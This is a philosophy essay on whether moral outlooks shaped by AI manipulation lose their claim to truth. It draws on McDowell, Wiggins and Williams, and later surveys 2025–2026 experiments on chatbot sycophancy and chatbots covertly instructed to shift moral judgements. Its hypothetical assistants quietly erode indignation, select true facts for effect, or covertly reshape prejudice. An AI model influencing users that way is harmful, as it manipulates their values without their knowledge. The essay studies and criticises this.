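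To earn truth, then, we must show that our conception of moral reasons is rich enough to distinguish improvements brought about by reasons from changes brought about by "merely manipulative persuasion". McDowell thinks Blackburn had the order wrong when he wrote that, in general, "reason follows where truth leads". We have no ground for thinking that the notion of truth applies until we can convince ourselves that reasons support some sensibilities over others.

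In the lecture, this demand applies to moral thought as a whole, and people in 2050 might meet it. They may be quite good at telling an argument from flattery when a politician wants their vote. But then they can also ask how they came to their view of frail parents, which is a more awkward question for them.

To answer this question, we need some idea of what a reason is. In *Moral Realism without Values*, Birondo (2006) develops an account from McDowell's work on which reasons for acting are simply some of the morally relevant facts of the situation. He is partly responding to Charles Larmore's objection that we may see that an act is cruel but can't see the reason nobody should do it. On Birondo's account, the reasons for going back to the old man include the facts that he can't get out of his chair and that nobody else will come. These facts are the same in 2050 as in 2030, so no new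 fact about him gave people a reason to change their minds.

This doesn't yet show that they changed their minds without reasons. People sometimes learn no new facts about a practice but come to see the importance of facts they already knew. Many who turned against slavery must have changed in this way. So it matters how the assistant influenced its users. It might have told them that daughters gave up jobs and friendships far more often than sons did, that some of the parents had been violent, and that people had been too quick to call it love when a woman had no choice. Users could weigh and answer these points. Or it might have replied a little less warmly and changed the subject whenever a user was angry about an abandoned parent. After some years of this, the anger would be gone, although no one had given the users any reason to think it was out of place.

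The running example is much closer to the second case. If the change happened that way, it was manipulation, meaning a change in someone's moral stance by means that don't work through reasons for the new stance. The outlook of 2050 would then fail this test because of how people came to hold it. This leaves open whether the failure discredits what they now think, since children also acquire their first moral responses largely without argument.

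### Is the feature really there?

Wiggins's test, as Okuda describes it, is easiest to apply when people have a response. Contempt for "clinging" parents, for example, may fail it. If clinging means asking for more help than one needs, someone who feels contempt for a parent who can't stand up is responding to a feature the parent doesn't have, and she can discover this without giving up the concept of clinging.

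People who feel nothing are harder to criticise, because they have no response to correct. Wiggins stresses that a response can occur without the property. The critic of 2050 needs the converse, that the property can be present without the response. This seems to be in the spirit of his view, but to use it she has to start from indignation and ask what property it responds to. A plausible answer is neglect, which is failing to give a dependant the care one owes him.

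Everyone in 2050 agrees that the father depended on his daughter and that she left, but they may deny that she owed him care. Nobody can settle whether she neglected him without taking a view about what children owe their parents, so this question is unlike the question of whether there is gas in the room.

Wiggins accepts that people can go on arguing about such questions. He calls them essentially contestable, a notion that goes back to the philosopher W. B. Gallie. Väyrynen sets out Gallie's criteria in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation*. An essentially contestable concept credits something with a valued achievement. It is internally complex, and people can describe it differently depending on how they weigh its components. It is also open, because circumstances may call for changes that nobody could have predicted. Democracy is one of Gallie's examples. It involves majority rule,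 self-government and an equal right to seek office, and people who value all three can disagree about which countries are democratic because they weigh them differently.

Neglect is a failing, not an achievement, but otherwise it resembles democracy. Whether someone has neglected a person depends on how helpless that person is, how great a sacrifice helping him would require, whether anyone else could help and what the two have been to each other. A daughter who could easily have telephoned a nurse is in a different position from one who would have had to give up her own children. New technology may change how much each consideration matters. If a cheap and reliable machine could look after the old man, leaving him with it might not be neglect.

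A contestable question may still have an answer, so defenders of the 2050 outlook can't infer from contestability alone that there is no right answer and that their opinion is as good as anyone's. Väyrynen points out that essential contestability does not make a dispute unresolvable in principle, however heated it is. He also argues that it isn't peculiar to values. Suppose you are in mild pain for hours one day and have a few short bursts of severe pain on another. Which day was more painful depends on how we weigh intensity against duration, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Yet Väyrynen denies that the word "painful" is evaluative in meaning. If he is right, the contestability of neglect doesn't show that moral questions are especially hopeless. Some comparisons are also clear even when others are contestable, since a day of toothache is more painful than a day without it.

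There is also a limit to what counts as contesting a concept. Someone who thinks the daughter's freedom outweighed her father's need has a view about neglect, and one can argue with her about it. Someone to whom his need counts for nothing has stopped using the concept, rather than taken an unusual view of it. The indifferent adults of 2050 seem closer to this second person. They could try to develop a view about neglect by working out a defence of what they already feel, and the critic would then have to take that defence seriously.

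So the 2050 outlook fails Wiggins's test if we grant three modest moral assumptions: that the daughter owed her father some care, that she could have given or arranged it without unreasonable sacrifice, and that there was nobody else to provide it.

### Nothing else to think

The people of 2050 might say that indignation is not their response. Wiggins's view gives this reply some support. Okuda reports that Wiggins accepts a kind of relativity, because when we say that a thing merits a response, we mean one of *our* responses. People acquire their value words through a particular history, and those who don't share a property–response pair may be unable to respond as we do. Wiggins asks only that people who differ understand how far they differ and how the difference came about.

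But Wiggins doesn't think every moral difference is like this. In "Moral Cognitivism, Moral Relativism and Motivating Moral Beliefs" (1990–91), he attacks what he calls the relativist's "insidious presumption of symmetry", the assumption that there is more than one plausible view on any moral question. His example is slavery. In a passage that Nir quotes in *Truth and the Limits of Ethical Thought*, Wiggins says that a defender of moral truth must be able to produce a wealth of considerations about slavery. As we work through them, we must eventually find that "there is nothing else to think" except that slavery is unjust and intolerable.

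If this works, it gives us what Wiggins calls a vindicatory explanation of people's agreement about slavery. The explanation has roughly this form:

1. Certain considerations bear on whether slavery is unjust.
2. They leave nothing else to think but that it is.
3. The people who agree that it is unjust do so because they have appreciated these considerations.

We can explain in the same way why a class of children agree that 7 + 5 = 12. They can count, and there is nothing else to think. If they had all copied the answer from one boy, they would still be right, but his answer would explain their agreement, and they would have agreed on 11 if he had written that.

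Wiggins grants that some people may think something else about slavery, as some may think that 7 + 5 = 11. But according to Nir, he thinks that people who reject such a truth deprive themselves of a workable scheme of moral ideas. They have opted out of the point of view that is to be "common between one person and another".

The agreement of 2050 does badly on this test. Nine people in ten think the daughter did nothing wrong, and they think so because the assistant weakened a feeling. This explanation includes no consideration that left them with nothing else to think, and they would have agreed just as readily had there been none. McDowell makes a related point about the claim that we would not hold a belief if it weren't true. He thinks we can defend this claim by showing that we would not have reached the belief without good reasons, provided that we judge those reasons from within moral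 thought. In the running example, people would have reached their belief even without good reasons.

However, the people of 2050 could be right by luck, like the children who copied. The test shows that their agreement is no evidence for what they agree on. To show that they are mistaken, a critic has to provide a vindicatory explanation for the opposite view. It isn't enough that nine people in ten held that view in 2030, since they may have held it because their parents had told them to or because they hoped to inherit the house.

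She would do best to choose a narrow claim. It is much more plausible that there is nothing else to think but that it is wrong to leave a helpless man alone when you know that nobody else will come and you could have found someone with a single telephone call. The same is not plausible of the broader claim that children must look after their parents themselves, whatever the parents were like and however heavy the burden. The considerations in favour of the narrow claim are familiar: he will be cold, hungry and frightened; he trusted her; the call would have taken her almost no effort; and any of us may one day be in his position. The indifferent adults of 2050 reject even this claim.

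### Those who have heard it all

People who know all these considerations and remain unconvinced pose a difficulty for Wiggins. Nir explains that Diamond raises it using the example of nineteenth-century writers who defended slavery. They argued publicly against its opponents and had every opportunity to go through the considerations. Similarly, a well-informed adult in 2050 can listen to everything the critic says about the old man and reply that she sees no problem.

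Wiggins can answer that such people think something that isn't there to be thought, and bear the consequences. Diamond goes further and holds that those who defended slavery no longer grasped the notion of justice, though they thought they were using it. On her view, their words expressed no coherent thought, and so none opposed to ours. This is a hard thing to say about articulate opponents, and the critic may not need to say it, since she can say instead that the adults of 2050 understand her perfectly well and are wrong.

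They may say the same about her. Nir defends Diamond by comparing the case with perception. We are sometimes under an illusion and can't tell, but it doesn't follow that we never see what is in front of us. Likewise, defenders of slavery thought their view undeniable, but that doesn't show that we are no better placed than they were. This answers someone who thinks that two confident parties must be equally well placed, but it doesn't help a person find out which party she belongs to. She still has to go back to the considerations and judge them as well as she can.

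Williams doubted that moral history contains vindications of the kind Wiggins was looking for. The New Republic's *No Easy Answers* describes his contrast between science and changes such as the passing of the *ancien régime*, the old order of monarchy and privilege in France. In his view, we can tell the history of science as one of arguments that one side won, but nobody refuted the defenders of the old order. Other ideas displaced theirs, and the defenders died out.

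The change between 2030 and 2050 is an extreme case of displacement, since nobody offered an argument for it. But if Williams is right about moral change in general, the 2030 outlook also displaced an earlier one, and neither outlook has a vindicatory explanation. Nothing about the assistant would then make the 2050 outlook worse by this standard. The history of slavery gives Williams some support because, as Nir notes, slavery's opponents had arguments and still failed to convince its defenders.

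But Wiggins's form of explanation only has to explain why those who now agree do so, and doesn't require the losing side to have been persuaded. Someone may condemn slavery because she has understood what it does to people, even if its last defenders died believing in it. Most of us probably first learned that slavery is wrong from a teacher, and only later learned the considerations against it. If we have gone through those considerations, and would change our minds if they turned out to be bad, they are at least part of the explanation of why we agree. Williams's contrast therefore gives us reason not to assume that a moral consensus has this sort of support, but it doesn't show that none can.

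### Ranking sensibilities by what they do for society

Blackburn also thinks that some sensibilities are better than others, and he calls a moral remark true if the sensibility behind it stands up to the right kind of criticism. He named this view quasi-realism. As McDowell describes it, some of the criticism is formal, such as the demand for consistency. McDowell says Blackburn "seems to suggest" that the rest comes from the function of moral thought, which is to help secure goods such as social order and co-operation.

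On this account we rank sensibilities first and use the ranking to decide which moral remarks are true. For McDowell, we begin instead with our understanding of what is really cruel or really funny, improve it by argument, and use it to work out which sensibilities are more discerning. He thinks humour shows what is wrong with ranking sensibilities from outside. We may deplore a joke for its bad taste, but that doesn't show it isn't extremely funny. And even if we knew what the sense of humour was for, we probably couldn't use that knowledge to tell a good sense of humour from a poor one.

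The two approaches may disagree about 2050. Frail old people produce little and cannot cause disorder, and adult children who stop worrying about them may work longer hours and quarrel less with their siblings. The indifferent sensibility might therefore rank higher for order and co-operation. But people who expect their own families to abandon them may become less willing to trust anyone, and if that effect is larger, the indifferent sensibility would rank lower. Someone who follows McDowell would consider the effects on society among other things, but would count the old man's misery against leaving him there even if society ran very smoothly without him.

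Blackburn would say that this relies on moral judgements when it ought to explain them. He holds that philosophers have to fit moralising into an account of the kinds of fact the world contains, and that citing the truth of moral verdicts is irrelevant to that task. McDowell answers that he isn't treating the verdicts he cites as beyond question. He agrees that co-operation and social order help explain why we bring children up to have moral responses, but he denies that we therefore have to picture those responses as reactions to a world without value, or judge them only by what they achieve.

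McDowell admits that criticism from within risks conferring "a bogus objectivity" on our own sensibility when it has no more reason on its side than any other. Ranking sensibilities by social function has an advantage here, since we can count strikes, riots and broken contracts without using the moral concepts in dispute. But an AI could also improve those figures by making people too docile to protest, and the figures would not show whether they had anything to protest about.

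## Does it count against a moral outlook that manipulation produced it?

In the running example, the users can fairly complain that the assistant manipulated them. It is less clear whether they also have grounds to doubt the outlook it left them with. If a swindler sells a tourist a street map he made up, and it happens to be accurate, he has cheated her, but the map will still get her back to her hotel.

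### The case against a manipulated outlook

If truth in ethics depends on the difference between giving people reasons and manipulating them, as McDowell holds, it seems a short step to condemning any outlook that manipulation produced:

1. People are entitled to call a moral stance true only if they hold it for good reasons.
2. People who hold a stance because someone manipulated them do not hold it for good reasons.
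3. So they are not entitled to call it true.

McDowell does not take this step himself. His demand concerns moral thought as a whole, whereas the first premise applies it to each person's stance on each question. But the second premise is weaker, because it confuses how people came to hold a stance with why they hold it now. For example, a boy stops pulling the cat's tail because his father shouts at him, but at thirty he leaves cats alone because pulling their tails hurts them.

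The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief by its origin instead of its merits. Williams (2002) agrees in *Truth and Truthfulness* that we can't dismiss a belief merely because one group caused another to hold it.

The argument does have some force against people who never acquire any better reason. If the boy grows up to leave cats alone only out of a dread of shouting that he can't explain, he behaves well, but something is missing from his stance. Any reason he gives for the stance must also be part of why he holds it, since people can usually think of something to say in their defence. A rough test is whether he would change his mind if the reason turned out to be false. An adult of 2050 may say that old people prefer their independence. If she then learns that they hate living alone and simply looks for another excuse, their preferences were never why she was calm.

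### Habit before reasons

McDowell can't insist that people have reasons for their moral responses from the start, because he follows Aristotle, who thought we become just or brave by first doing just or brave things under someone else's direction. Parents make a small child share her toys long before she can understand why she should. They praise her, frown at her and sometimes simply insist. Since none of this gives her reasons for sharing, much of ordinary upbringing counts as manipulation on the definition used so far.

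McDowell calls the result of such training second nature. In his replies to critics in *Reason and Nature* (2000), he describes it as a way of being that a creature acquires through something like training. Rolling over on command can be second nature to a dog. Human second nature includes language, and with it the ability to respond to reasons. In *Mind and World* (1994), he uses the German word *Bildung*, meaning formation or education, for the upbringing that produces this ability. He accepts that *Bildung* opens people's eyes to reasons, provided we don't suppose that the reasons were laid out in advance, independently of anything human.

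McDowell introduced the idea to relieve the worry that our ability to respond to reasons must be supernatural. The worry arises because natural science explains events by laws, and explaining what someone did by her reasons seems to be a different kind of explanation. He answers that children normally acquire this ability as they mature, much as they later go through puberty, and that neither is supernatural.

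This answer doesn't require McDowell to explain how training turns into responsiveness to reasons. In the same volume, Gubeljic and colleagues press him for an explanation. They point out that upbringing shapes a child's capacities while she is already using some of them, so it is hard to separate the part of the process that natural laws govern from the part they don't. McDowell says he wants to sidestep the demand. That may be fair given his purpose, but it means he has no ready account of what distinguishes a good parent from someone who indoctrinates children.

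We also can't tell them apart by calling the result second nature. McDowell agrees with another critic, Christoph Jedan, that vices are as much second nature to the people who have them as virtues are. In "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), he makes a related point by imagining a wolf that has acquired reason. Wolves need to hunt together, but this wolf can ask why it shouldn't idle through the hunt and still take its share of the meat. Facts about what wolves need won't settle that question. The adults of 2050 also have a second nature, and leaving a frail parent alone may feel entirely natural to them.

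*Second Nature, Phronesis, and Ethical Outlooks* distinguishes two ways McDowell speaks of second nature. In one of them, practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*) is an example of second nature, and the paper argues that practical wisdom remains the same even as ethical outlooks vary. If so, we should judge an upbringing by how well it equips people to think about new cases as well as by the outlook it hands on.

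### Conversion

An adult's moral outlook can also change without argument. Williams held that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motives she already has. Suppose a son doesn't care about his father and has no other motive from which he could reason his way to a visit. On Williams's view, he has no reason to visit, even if we would like to tell him he does.

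McDowell replied in his 1995 essay *Might there be external reasons?* that the son may have had a reason all along, one that a better upbringing would have enabled him to see. Deliberating from his existing motives may never bring him to see it, and it may take something more like a conversion to do so.

*The Nature and Rationality of Conversion* starts from the drawing in which one person sees a duck and another a rabbit. Similarly, one person may see that friendship demands his help where another sees only an opportunity for himself. A son who has always seen his father as a drain on his weekends might spend a fortnight in hospital without a visitor, and afterwards see his father as a man waiting for someone to come. He hasn't deduced this from his earlier desires. But if he now sees the situation rightly, McDowell thinks we can say he has become aware of a reason he had all along.

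So McDowell can't hold that a change of outlook is bad whenever something other than reasons caused it. A conversion is such a change, and it counts as an improvement because of what the person can see afterwards. Cadilha (2019) objects that McDowell's picture of practical rationality is unrealistic, partly because cognitive biases can affect moral behaviour. If she is right, non-rational influences still affect even people with an excellent upbringing, and a rule condemning every outlook shaped by such influences would condemn all of ours.

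Williams regards the claim that upbringing, conversion and manipulation are all the same thing as a rhetorical device that goes back at least to the Greek sophists. Someone takes a distinction between a higher thing and a lower one, such as argument and force, and announces that everything is really the lower one. Williams concedes that this can make people more realistic about argument, but it does nothing to explain the difference between listening to a man and being punched by him.

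### The reasons people can now give

One way to draw the distinction is to ignore the origin and examine the finished outlook. McDowell does this when Jedan asks how we could tell which of several rival second natures gets things right. He answers that we have to think about the questions on which they disagree. He borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of a sailor who has to repair his ship piece by piece while afloat in it.

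McDowell gives the example of a man disillusioned by the Salem witch trials, who used to experience certain women as witches and now reproaches himself for it. He couldn't help seeing them that way at the time, and he presumably got the idea of a witch from the people around him. McDowell allows that we can question how far to hold people responsible for concepts current in their culture. But the man's idea was wrong because it fitted nobody, and it would have been just as wrong if he had thought of it himself.

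Judging outlooks in this way avoids the genetic fallacy. It would also clear the boy who learned from his father's shouting, provided that he can now say what is wrong with hurting cats and means it. The weakness is that people can scrutinise their views only with the ideas available to them. McDowell accepts that careful reflection may leave someone confident in a view that others do not share, and that a correct view may be unattainable from some cultural positions. An adult of 2050 might examine her opinions honestly and approve of them because she has never met a good objection. If she knew that her calm came from the assistant, she would know which of her opinions to examine hardest.

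### Learning where an outlook came from

Williams's Critical Theory Test uses this kind of knowledge. It is named after a tradition of social criticism associated with the Frankfurt School, whose members wanted to show how people come to accept arrangements that harm them. Newey warns in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* that even if rulers win their subjects' assent, the disposition to accept the regime may be "an artefact of power".

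Williams begins with a society in which one group has more power than another, and both accept a story that justifies this. If the weaker group accepts the story only because of the stronger group's power, he argues, their acceptance can't make the arrangement just. It is hard to say, though, which uses of power discredit a belief. Jürgen Habermas had suggested asking what people would agree on in a discussion free from improper power. Williams doubts that we can say before the discussion which kinds of power are improper. Even a good argument has power over people, and teachers have a great deal of it; he describes much successful education as "a benign form of seduction".

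He therefore proposes asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. A pupil who learned geometry only because the law kept her in school needn't doubt Pythagoras when she remembers this. For people who believe that an unequal society is just, Williams imagines a series of reflections, which run roughly as follows:

1. They believe that the system is basically just.
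2. They realise that they believe this only because members of the more powerful group trained them to.
3. They see that these instructors are in a position to vouch for the system only if it is in fact just.
4. They see that there are perfectly good explanations of why the instructors believe in their own authority, and that these explanations don't imply that the system is just.

By the end, the training no longer gives them any reason to believe that the system is just. Geometry is different because people would have no obvious reason to teach it unless it were likely to be true, and because the lessons themselves suggest how a pupil might check it without relying on the teacher.

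Williams thinks we can extend the test to other moral beliefs. If someone learns that she accepts a moral claim only because of another party's power, and that this party gains from her accepting it, she has no reason to keep accepting it. Suppose the company behind the assistant earned more from users with free evenings, and designed it to make them less concerned about their parents. Their calm would then be due to the company's income and have nothing to do with what parents need. An adult of 2050 who learned this could no longer treat her calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

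But Williams's test is about beliefs, and the assistant removed a feeling, which may not return when the adult of 2050 learns why it went. A patient whose jaw is numb from an injection still can't feel her tooth after the dentist explains the numbness. But she learns that the lack of pain doesn't show the tooth is healthy, and she can look at the X-ray instead. The adult of 2050 can likewise stop relying on her calm and think about what leaving the old man alone does to him.

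How much the test reveals depends on what else we imagine people believing when they learn the truth. If they keep all their present beliefs, almost any outlook passes. The adults of 2050 might hear exactly how the assistant worked and be grateful to it for curing them of a painful habit. If we give them the beliefs of 2030 instead, their outlook will fail, but only because we chose beliefs that already condemn it. To avoid both problems, Williams starts from their present beliefs and imagines them going through a process of criticism in which the question about origins plays a large part.

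That process requires people who are willing to reflect. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the rulers use conditioning and drugs so effectively that it never occurs to the people they control to ask whether their society is just. Williams thinks a version of his principle still condemns their situation, but he hardly considers it a case of false consciousness, since so little consciousness is involved. If people in 2050 never wonder about frail parents at all, their outlook hasn't survived the test, because nobody has applied it.

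*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in people's use of AI systems, contains a practical version of the idea. Its rubric for classifying conversations distinguishes distortion of a user's values from legitimate development. A shift counts as distortion only if there is explicit evidence that the user connects it, or her regret about it, with something the AI said or did. Typically, she later says she felt "talked into" a moral position. This is a sensible precaution for researchers who don't want to blame AI for every change of mind, but a user can have such regrets only if she has kept enough of her old outlook to object to the new one. The rubric also contrasts distortion with positions that fit the user's "authentic self", and an adult whom the assistant has influenced since childhood may have no other self to compare them with.

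Learning where an outlook came from can also strengthen it. In her foreword to the 2025 edition of Williams's book, Miranda Fricker explains that he wanted to trace the value of truthfulness to basic human needs, such as the need to share information, so that people could know where it came from and still value it. If a woman learns that her mother trained her to be kind because unkind children make one another miserable, she has learned a reason to value kindness.

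For sensibility theory, it also matters whether the test belongs to moral thought or comes from outside it. In a parallel dispute in political philosophy, Aytac (2022) argues in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* that Williams's principle is in tension with his aim of drawing political norms from political life itself. The problem seems less serious in ethics. Williams says the test serves people's interest in freedom, especially in not being in someone else's power without knowing it. That is a moral concern, so a critic who relies on it is still using one part of moral thought to criticise another, as McDowell allows.

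### Did the influence follow the merits?

A thermometer stuck at twenty degrees is sometimes right, but not because it responds to the temperature. We might similarly ask whether a moral influence would have led people to a different view if a different view had been right. This test is hard to apply directly, because we struggle to imagine a world exactly like ours except that leaving a helpless man alone is harmless fun. Comparing cases within this world is easier. A good parent who wants her son to be gentle will tell him off for kicking a dog, but reassure him if he is upset that the vet has to give it an injection. Her responses vary with the case, whereas the assistant weakened indignation about abandoned parents whether or not anyone had neglected them.

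Looking only at the method is not enough, because a bigot can teach contempt for foreigners with the same frowns and praise that another parent uses to teach kindness. The two parents differ in what they respond to when they decide whether to frown. The good parent frowns because a dog is in pain. The same method could as easily have instilled the opposite attitude, but this parent would not have instilled it, because she was responding to the dog's pain.

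We can't say whether an influence was following the merits without making a moral judgement about what merits indignation. Williams observes that there is no agreement about which ways of investigating moral claims, or of passing them on, favour the truth. Defenders of the 2050 outlook could say that the assistant did follow the merits, because the indignation it removed was never called for. McDowell would not be troubled by the need for moral judgement, but the critic and her opponents may repeat their disagreement when they judge what merits indignation.

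Sometimes, though, they can agree that an influence went wrong without agreeing on what is right. Imagine the company made its users indifferent to frail parents in countries where it sold leisure services, and made them indignant in countries where it sold nursing care. Nobody on either side thinks that what a daughter owes her father depends on the company's sales. If families' circumstances were otherwise the same, the assistant must have misled one population or the other. It remains an open question which one, but neither population can take its own response as evidence.

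### Four ways of changing someone

**A drug that removes indignation.** Someone secretly adds a drug to a town's water supply, and the residents stop feeling indignant about anything. They still remember how they used the word "callous", so some may work out that the daughter acted callously, though without feeling indignant. Others conclude from their calm that she did nothing wrong. If their calm is their only reason, their opinion does badly on every count. They have no answer to the father's need, they should stop trusting their calm once they learn about the drug, and the drug would have calmed them whatever anyone had done to him. This discredits their opinion but doesn't prove it false.

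It would be different if a judge who knew she was prone to rages took a small dose before hearings to listen better. The dose would work by the same chemistry, but she would be using it to correct a response she had good reason to think excessive.

A good mother makes her five-year-old daughter visit her grandfather every Sunday. She doesn't argue for the visits, but trains the girl by praising her for going and frowning when she sulks. At twenty-five, the daughter goes because he is lonely and brightens when she arrives, which are good reasons and now her own. She has also begun to notice other people's loneliness.

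She might become suspicious if she applied Williams's test, because her mother will be old one day and has an interest in raising a daughter who visits. But the visits also let the daughter check what her mother taught her, since she could see for herself what they meant to the old man. Geometry lessons give students a similar way to check what they are taught. We can also suppose that her mother let her stay at home when she was ill, and never sent her to see a great-uncle who bullied her. The training was sensitive to what the child really owed people, so the fact that it began with frowns doesn't count against her outlook.

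An AI could influence someone's moral outlook by presenting only true but selected considerations. For example, a woman asks an assistant whether she should keep caring for her father. It tells her true stories about daughters who lost their careers, parents who exploited their children's guilt, and carers who fell ill, but never mentions what usually happens to people in her father's condition when nobody cares for them. She thinks carefully about what she has heard and decides to leave.

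*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) suggests that present chatbots can change people's moral views in short exchanges, but the philosophical difficulty would be the same if the conversation had lasted a year. The assistant worked through reasons for the new stance, so it did not manipulate her on the definition used so far. Yet it influenced her in a way she would probably object to, and it might have persuaded her to stay by selecting different truths.

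Her reasons are genuine, but she has not tested them against the considerations the assistant omitted. When she learns about the omission, she should reconsider her view, though she needn't drop it. If the assistant chose what to tell her by its likely effect, and would have argued the other way for a different client, it wasn't choosing on the merits. We should treat her view as unsettled until she has considered what the assistant left out.

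Barristers also present only one side, but we don't usually call them manipulators, because everyone in court knows their role and another barrister will answer them. If everybody relies on the same assistant, there may be no one to present the other side. The remedy for this woman is at least simple, because she can still respond to the missing considerations if someone tells her about them, whereas people who have taken the drug may hear them all and feel nothing.

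**An AI that removes a prejudice by non-rational means.** A man despises people who speak with a certain regional accent. Without telling him, his AI assistant starts using that accent when it gives him good news and reads to him at night. After some months, his contempt is gone. He has heard no argument, and this is manipulation under the definition.

Even so, he can now give an excellent reason for his new outlook, which is that an accent tells you nothing about what a person deserves. He might be furious to learn what the assistant did, but he would hardly want his contempt back. Whether the influence followed the merits depends on why the assistant acted. If it acted because the accent doesn't merit contempt, it was responding to the right thing. If its makers merely wanted to sell him holidays in that region, his outlook improved only by luck, though he still has his own reason to keep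 it.

He may still have a legitimate complaint, because the assistant had power over him that he didn't know about, and Williams thinks people have an interest in being free from such power. But he can make this complaint without giving up anything he now believes about people with the accent.

| Case | Can people give good reasons for the outlook now? | Would it survive their learning its origin? | Did the influence follow the merits? | Verdict on the outlook |
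|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that removes indignation | No, if they have only their calm to go on | No | No | Discredited, though not shown to be false |
| Good parent's training | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the whole | Sound |
| AI that selects true considerations | Some, but untested against the omissions | Only if it also survives the omitted considerations | No, if it chose them for their effect | Unsettled until she hears the rest |
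| AI that removes a prejudice | Yes | Yes, though he may resent the method | Only if it acted because the contempt was unmerited | Sound, with a complaint against the AI |

The drug and the removal of the prejudice both work by non-rational means, but the verdicts on the resulting outlooks differ, so a bad origin isn't enough to condemn an outlook. But it does deprive people of one kind of support for their outlook. Normally, our calm about something is some evidence that it is harmless, because we assume that our feelings have developed through contact with harmful and harmless things. Once we learn that something unrelated produced the calm, we have to find other support for the opinion that the thing is harmless or give that opinion up.

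The adults of 2050 would prefer to compare themselves with the man who lost his prejudice. They may say that people in 2030 were prejudiced against daughters who wanted lives of their own, and that the assistant removed the prejudice. This could be partly true. If they now notice sacrifices that people in 2030 overlooked, a critic should admit that they have gained something.

But the man in the example lost his contempt without having to stop noticing anything. He used to dismiss people as soon as they spoke, and now he can hear what they are telling him. The adults of 2050, by contrast, know that the old man is cold and can't get out of his chair, and they give this no weight. They could have learned to take the daughter's exhaustion seriously and still gone to see whether the old man had eaten.

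## Do people notice and object when an AI has shifted their moral judgement?

An adult of 2050 could find a good deal wrong with her calm about frail parents through internal criticism, but she would first have to suspect that it needed examining. Nobody has run an experiment on a change as large as the one in the running example, but in 2025 and 2026 several groups of researchers used chatbots to shift people's moral or political judgements by smaller amounts. Some also asked people what they thought of the chatbot, or checked later whether the change had lasted.

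### An AI that takes your side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users and agree with them. Across 11 language models, all now at least a year old, the AI endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than human advisers did.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone in a quarrel whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either backed or criticised that person. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI over eight rounds of live chat. Those whose AI took their side rated themselves about one point more "in the right", on a seven-point scale, than those whose AI opposed them. They were also half a point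 less willing to apologise or put things right. The imagined quarrels produced larger differences, of 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, against 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering one.

These figures compare two extremes. According to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version of the AI in the live chat was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. There was no neutral version, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more apologetic.

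If criticism caused much of the effect, the result is partly encouraging. The flattering replies mentioned the other person and her point of view less often. Someone whose AI reminds her how a quarrel looks to her sister has been given a reason to ring her sister, and may judge better as a result. But an AI that condemns every user will condemn some unfairly, and nobody checked who was to blame in the real quarrels.

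### Principles and small wrongs

Other researchers have tried to change how people judge moral questions in general. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots. One argued from deontology, the view that certain rules bind us whatever the results, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the most well-being overall. In their first study, 124 people each discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the chatbots.

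Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may care a great deal about the rule against killing, or very little about the number of deaths, and we can't tell which from her answer. The researchers used a method that estimates these two inclinations separately from the whole set of answers. After the discussions, each group leaned towards its own chatbot's principles. The groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. With a gap of that size, the average member of one group scores higher than roughly four in five members of the other.

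Neither chatbot detectably weakened the inclination it argued against. People who talked to the utilitarian chatbot gave more weight to results, but on this measure they cared about rules as much as before. This is very different from the running example, where the assistant causes people to lose a response.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* comes closer to that case. In this experiment at the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. They then discussed some of these acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale and for strictness when it was below. Among the 47 people who came back for a second session, ratings of the acts it tried to excuse fell from 7.5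 to 7.0. Ratings of the acts it tried to condemn rose from 3.2 to 4.4, though only 26 people had given any ratings low enough for the chatbot to try to raise.

People who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a more ordinary one the next time, with or without a chatbot. This chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so that tendency could produce the same pattern. The researchers report further analyses that rule this out, but the experiment had so few participants that it needs repeating. The shift towards leniency was also modest. People who move from 7.5 to 7.0 still think the manager did something clearly wrong.

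### Do people weigh the reasons?

On the definition of manipulation used so far, whether these changes count as manipulation depends on whether they worked through reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish two ways an AI can persuade someone. She may find its reasons convincing, which can help her grow morally, or she may simply defer to it, which can hold her back. In their first study, AI advice on everyday dilemmas persuaded people as much as human advice did, although people rated the human advisers as more trustworthy.

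In the third study, an AI gave advice with good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons. The advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none. Absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive, which would suggest that people did not accept just anything.

This looks bad for the people who received good reasons, because those reasons may have had little to do with why they changed their minds. Deferring to an adviser can be reasonable, though. A patient who takes her doctor's advice without hearing the evidence has a reason to take it if she has grounds for thinking the doctor competent. But people in these studies seem to have judged each reply separately when deciding whether to defer, rather than considering how good the AI's earlier advice had been.

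People may also follow an AI to a conclusion most of them would normally reject. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people will give a plainly wrong answer about the length of a line if everyone else in the room has just given it. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) adapts his method to moral dilemmas. Its 165 participants saw answers that went against accepted moral norms, and an AI that explained its answers influenced them about as much as a human majority did.

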